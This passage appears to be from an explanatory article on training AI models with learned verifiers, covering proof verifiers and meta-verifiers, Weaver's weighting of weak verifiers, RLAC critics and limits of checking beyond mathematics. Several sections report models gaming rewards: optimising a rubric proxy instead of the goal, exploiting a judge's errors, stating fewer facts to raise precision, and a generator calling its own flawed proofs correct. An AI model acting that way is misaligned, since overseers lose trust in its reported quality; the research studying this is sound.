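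As the generator improved, it wrote proofs whose faults were harder to find. The system labelled these proofs by running the verifier many times and using the meta-verifier to check any faults it reported. A proof got a low grade if enough runs found faults that the meta-verifier confirmed, and full marks if none did. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all the human ones.

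For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of proofs, analysed each 64 times, and used the reported faults to write better versions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. Human experts graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Later systems have done much better, but the expert grades are still good evidence that a learned verifier can guide heavy search without filling the results with proofs that are convincing but wrong.

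Repeated checking helps less when a flaw is harder to spot. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of spotting a flaw, all 64 analyses miss it only 4% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they all miss it 53% of the time, and if the verifier can't detect the flaw at all, running it again doesn't help. The meta-verifier raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier itself scored that quality, and the accuracy of the grades didn't change.

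Checking research proofs leaves more room for error than checking competition proofs. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites QEDBench, a test in which some judges gave nearly perfect scores to false derivations. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared a checker that examines every step with three simpler ones on 21 research-level proofs. The simpler checkers accepted flawed proofs, while the strict one found the fatal error in all ten invalid proofs. It passed eight of the eleven valid proofs and stopped at the other three because they left conventions unstated. Ten invalid proofs are too few to show that it rarely misses errors, since a checker that missed a quarter of flawed proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

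### Combining weak verifiers

If no single verifier is good enough, a developer can combine many, giving more weight to the accurate ones. Measuring their accuracy normally takes labelled answers. Weaver, a method from Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues' *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), estimates it mainly from how often the verifiers agree.

Suppose half of all answers are correct, and three verifiers judge them with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, making mistakes independently. Two verifiers with accuracies a and b agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), so the three pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time. Someone who knows only these agreement rates can calculate the three accuracies, assuming the verifiers are better than chance. Weaver does this for many verifiers at once and uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how many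 answers are correct.

Using 33 reward models and judges, Saad-Falcon and colleagues chose among 100 answers per question from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. These are the averages over four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions:

| Selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
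| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection (coverage) | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about four-fifths of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection. A 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate Weaver's combined score kept about 98% of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute.

The estimate assumes that the verifiers make mistakes independently. If the two weaker verifiers in the example shared a bias and agreed 80% of the time instead of 62%, the same calculation would rate the 80% verifier at 97% and the 90% verifier at 75%, giving the shared bias more weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the benefit of adding verifiers shrank because they had correlated biases on hard questions. Weaver also had trouble on a set of competition problems where very few answers were correct. All these tasks have known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the weights would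 work for essays.

### Critics that look for one failure

An output that must meet many requirements fails if it breaks just one of them. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reduce checking. A critic model identifies a specific requirement that the output probably breaks, such as a doubtful date in a biography or an input that might crash a program, and an external validator checks only that point. The critic is rewarded if the output fails this check, and the generator is rewarded if it passes. Both models train together, so the critic keeps searching for new weaknesses.

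The validator in the biography experiment compared claims with Wikipedia. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote eight-sentence biographies in which 88.9% of the facts were correct, up from 65.3%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks, compared with this method's 77,000. Training with an ordinary reward model reached 72.3%. In programming, the average benchmark score was only slightly higher, at 56.6 compared with 55.9 for training on a fixed set of tests.

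Wu and colleagues also froze the critic to see whether it needed to keep learning. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. In the biographies, the frozen critic led to slightly higher factual precision (82.5% against 81.7%), but the generator achieved this by stating fewer facts, with 17.8 correct ones per biography instead of 21.6.

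When the validator gave random verdicts instead, the generator ended up slightly worse than before training. The critic can identify what to check, but a separate validator has to check it reliably. A reference work can settle a date and a program can run a test, but if the critic objects that an essay's argument is unconvincing, the validator has to be another judge.

### Can checking stay ahead of producing?

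Shao and colleagues argue that checking a proof can be easier than writing one, since people can find faults in a proof without knowing the solution. A verifier that uses more compute per proof can label difficult cases, learn from them, and so stay ahead of the generator it trains.

Mahmoud and colleagues are more doubtful about rubric-based rewards, which they write "remain proxy objectives" because training teaches a model to score well on the rubric rather than to achieve what the rubric is meant to measure. *Theorist Toolbox* argues that the verdict on a machine-written proof has to come from a source that "the prover cannot satisfy by agreement", such as the kernel of a proof assistant.

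A model that can produce an answer can't necessarily check it. Before its special training, DeepSeek's generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults in them. The final system closed much of that gap, and its competition proofs were graded by experts rather than by the reward it had trained on. But the same model wrote and checked those proofs, so a misunderstanding could affect both, and the contests had only 24 problems.

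Optimising against a judge can clearly make it a less reliable guide to quality. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini's errors became the main source of new credit, and the tests proposed by Wu and colleagues' frozen critic exposed real bugs less often as training went on. How soon this happens depends on the judge, since the rate of wrong credits from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B didn't rise over an entire training run. The panel still judged the answers worse overall after that run, because GPT-OSS-120B was applying an incomplete rubric.

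Checking also gets harder as a task moves away from mathematics. A verifier can reject a proof by finding one confirmed fault, but an essay may have no single fault and still be dull. Career advice may look sensible and turn out badly five years later, and the value of a research direction may be unclear until somebody has pursued it. For such tasks, nobody yet has an easy way to get the labels a verifier would need to keep improving as the generator improves.
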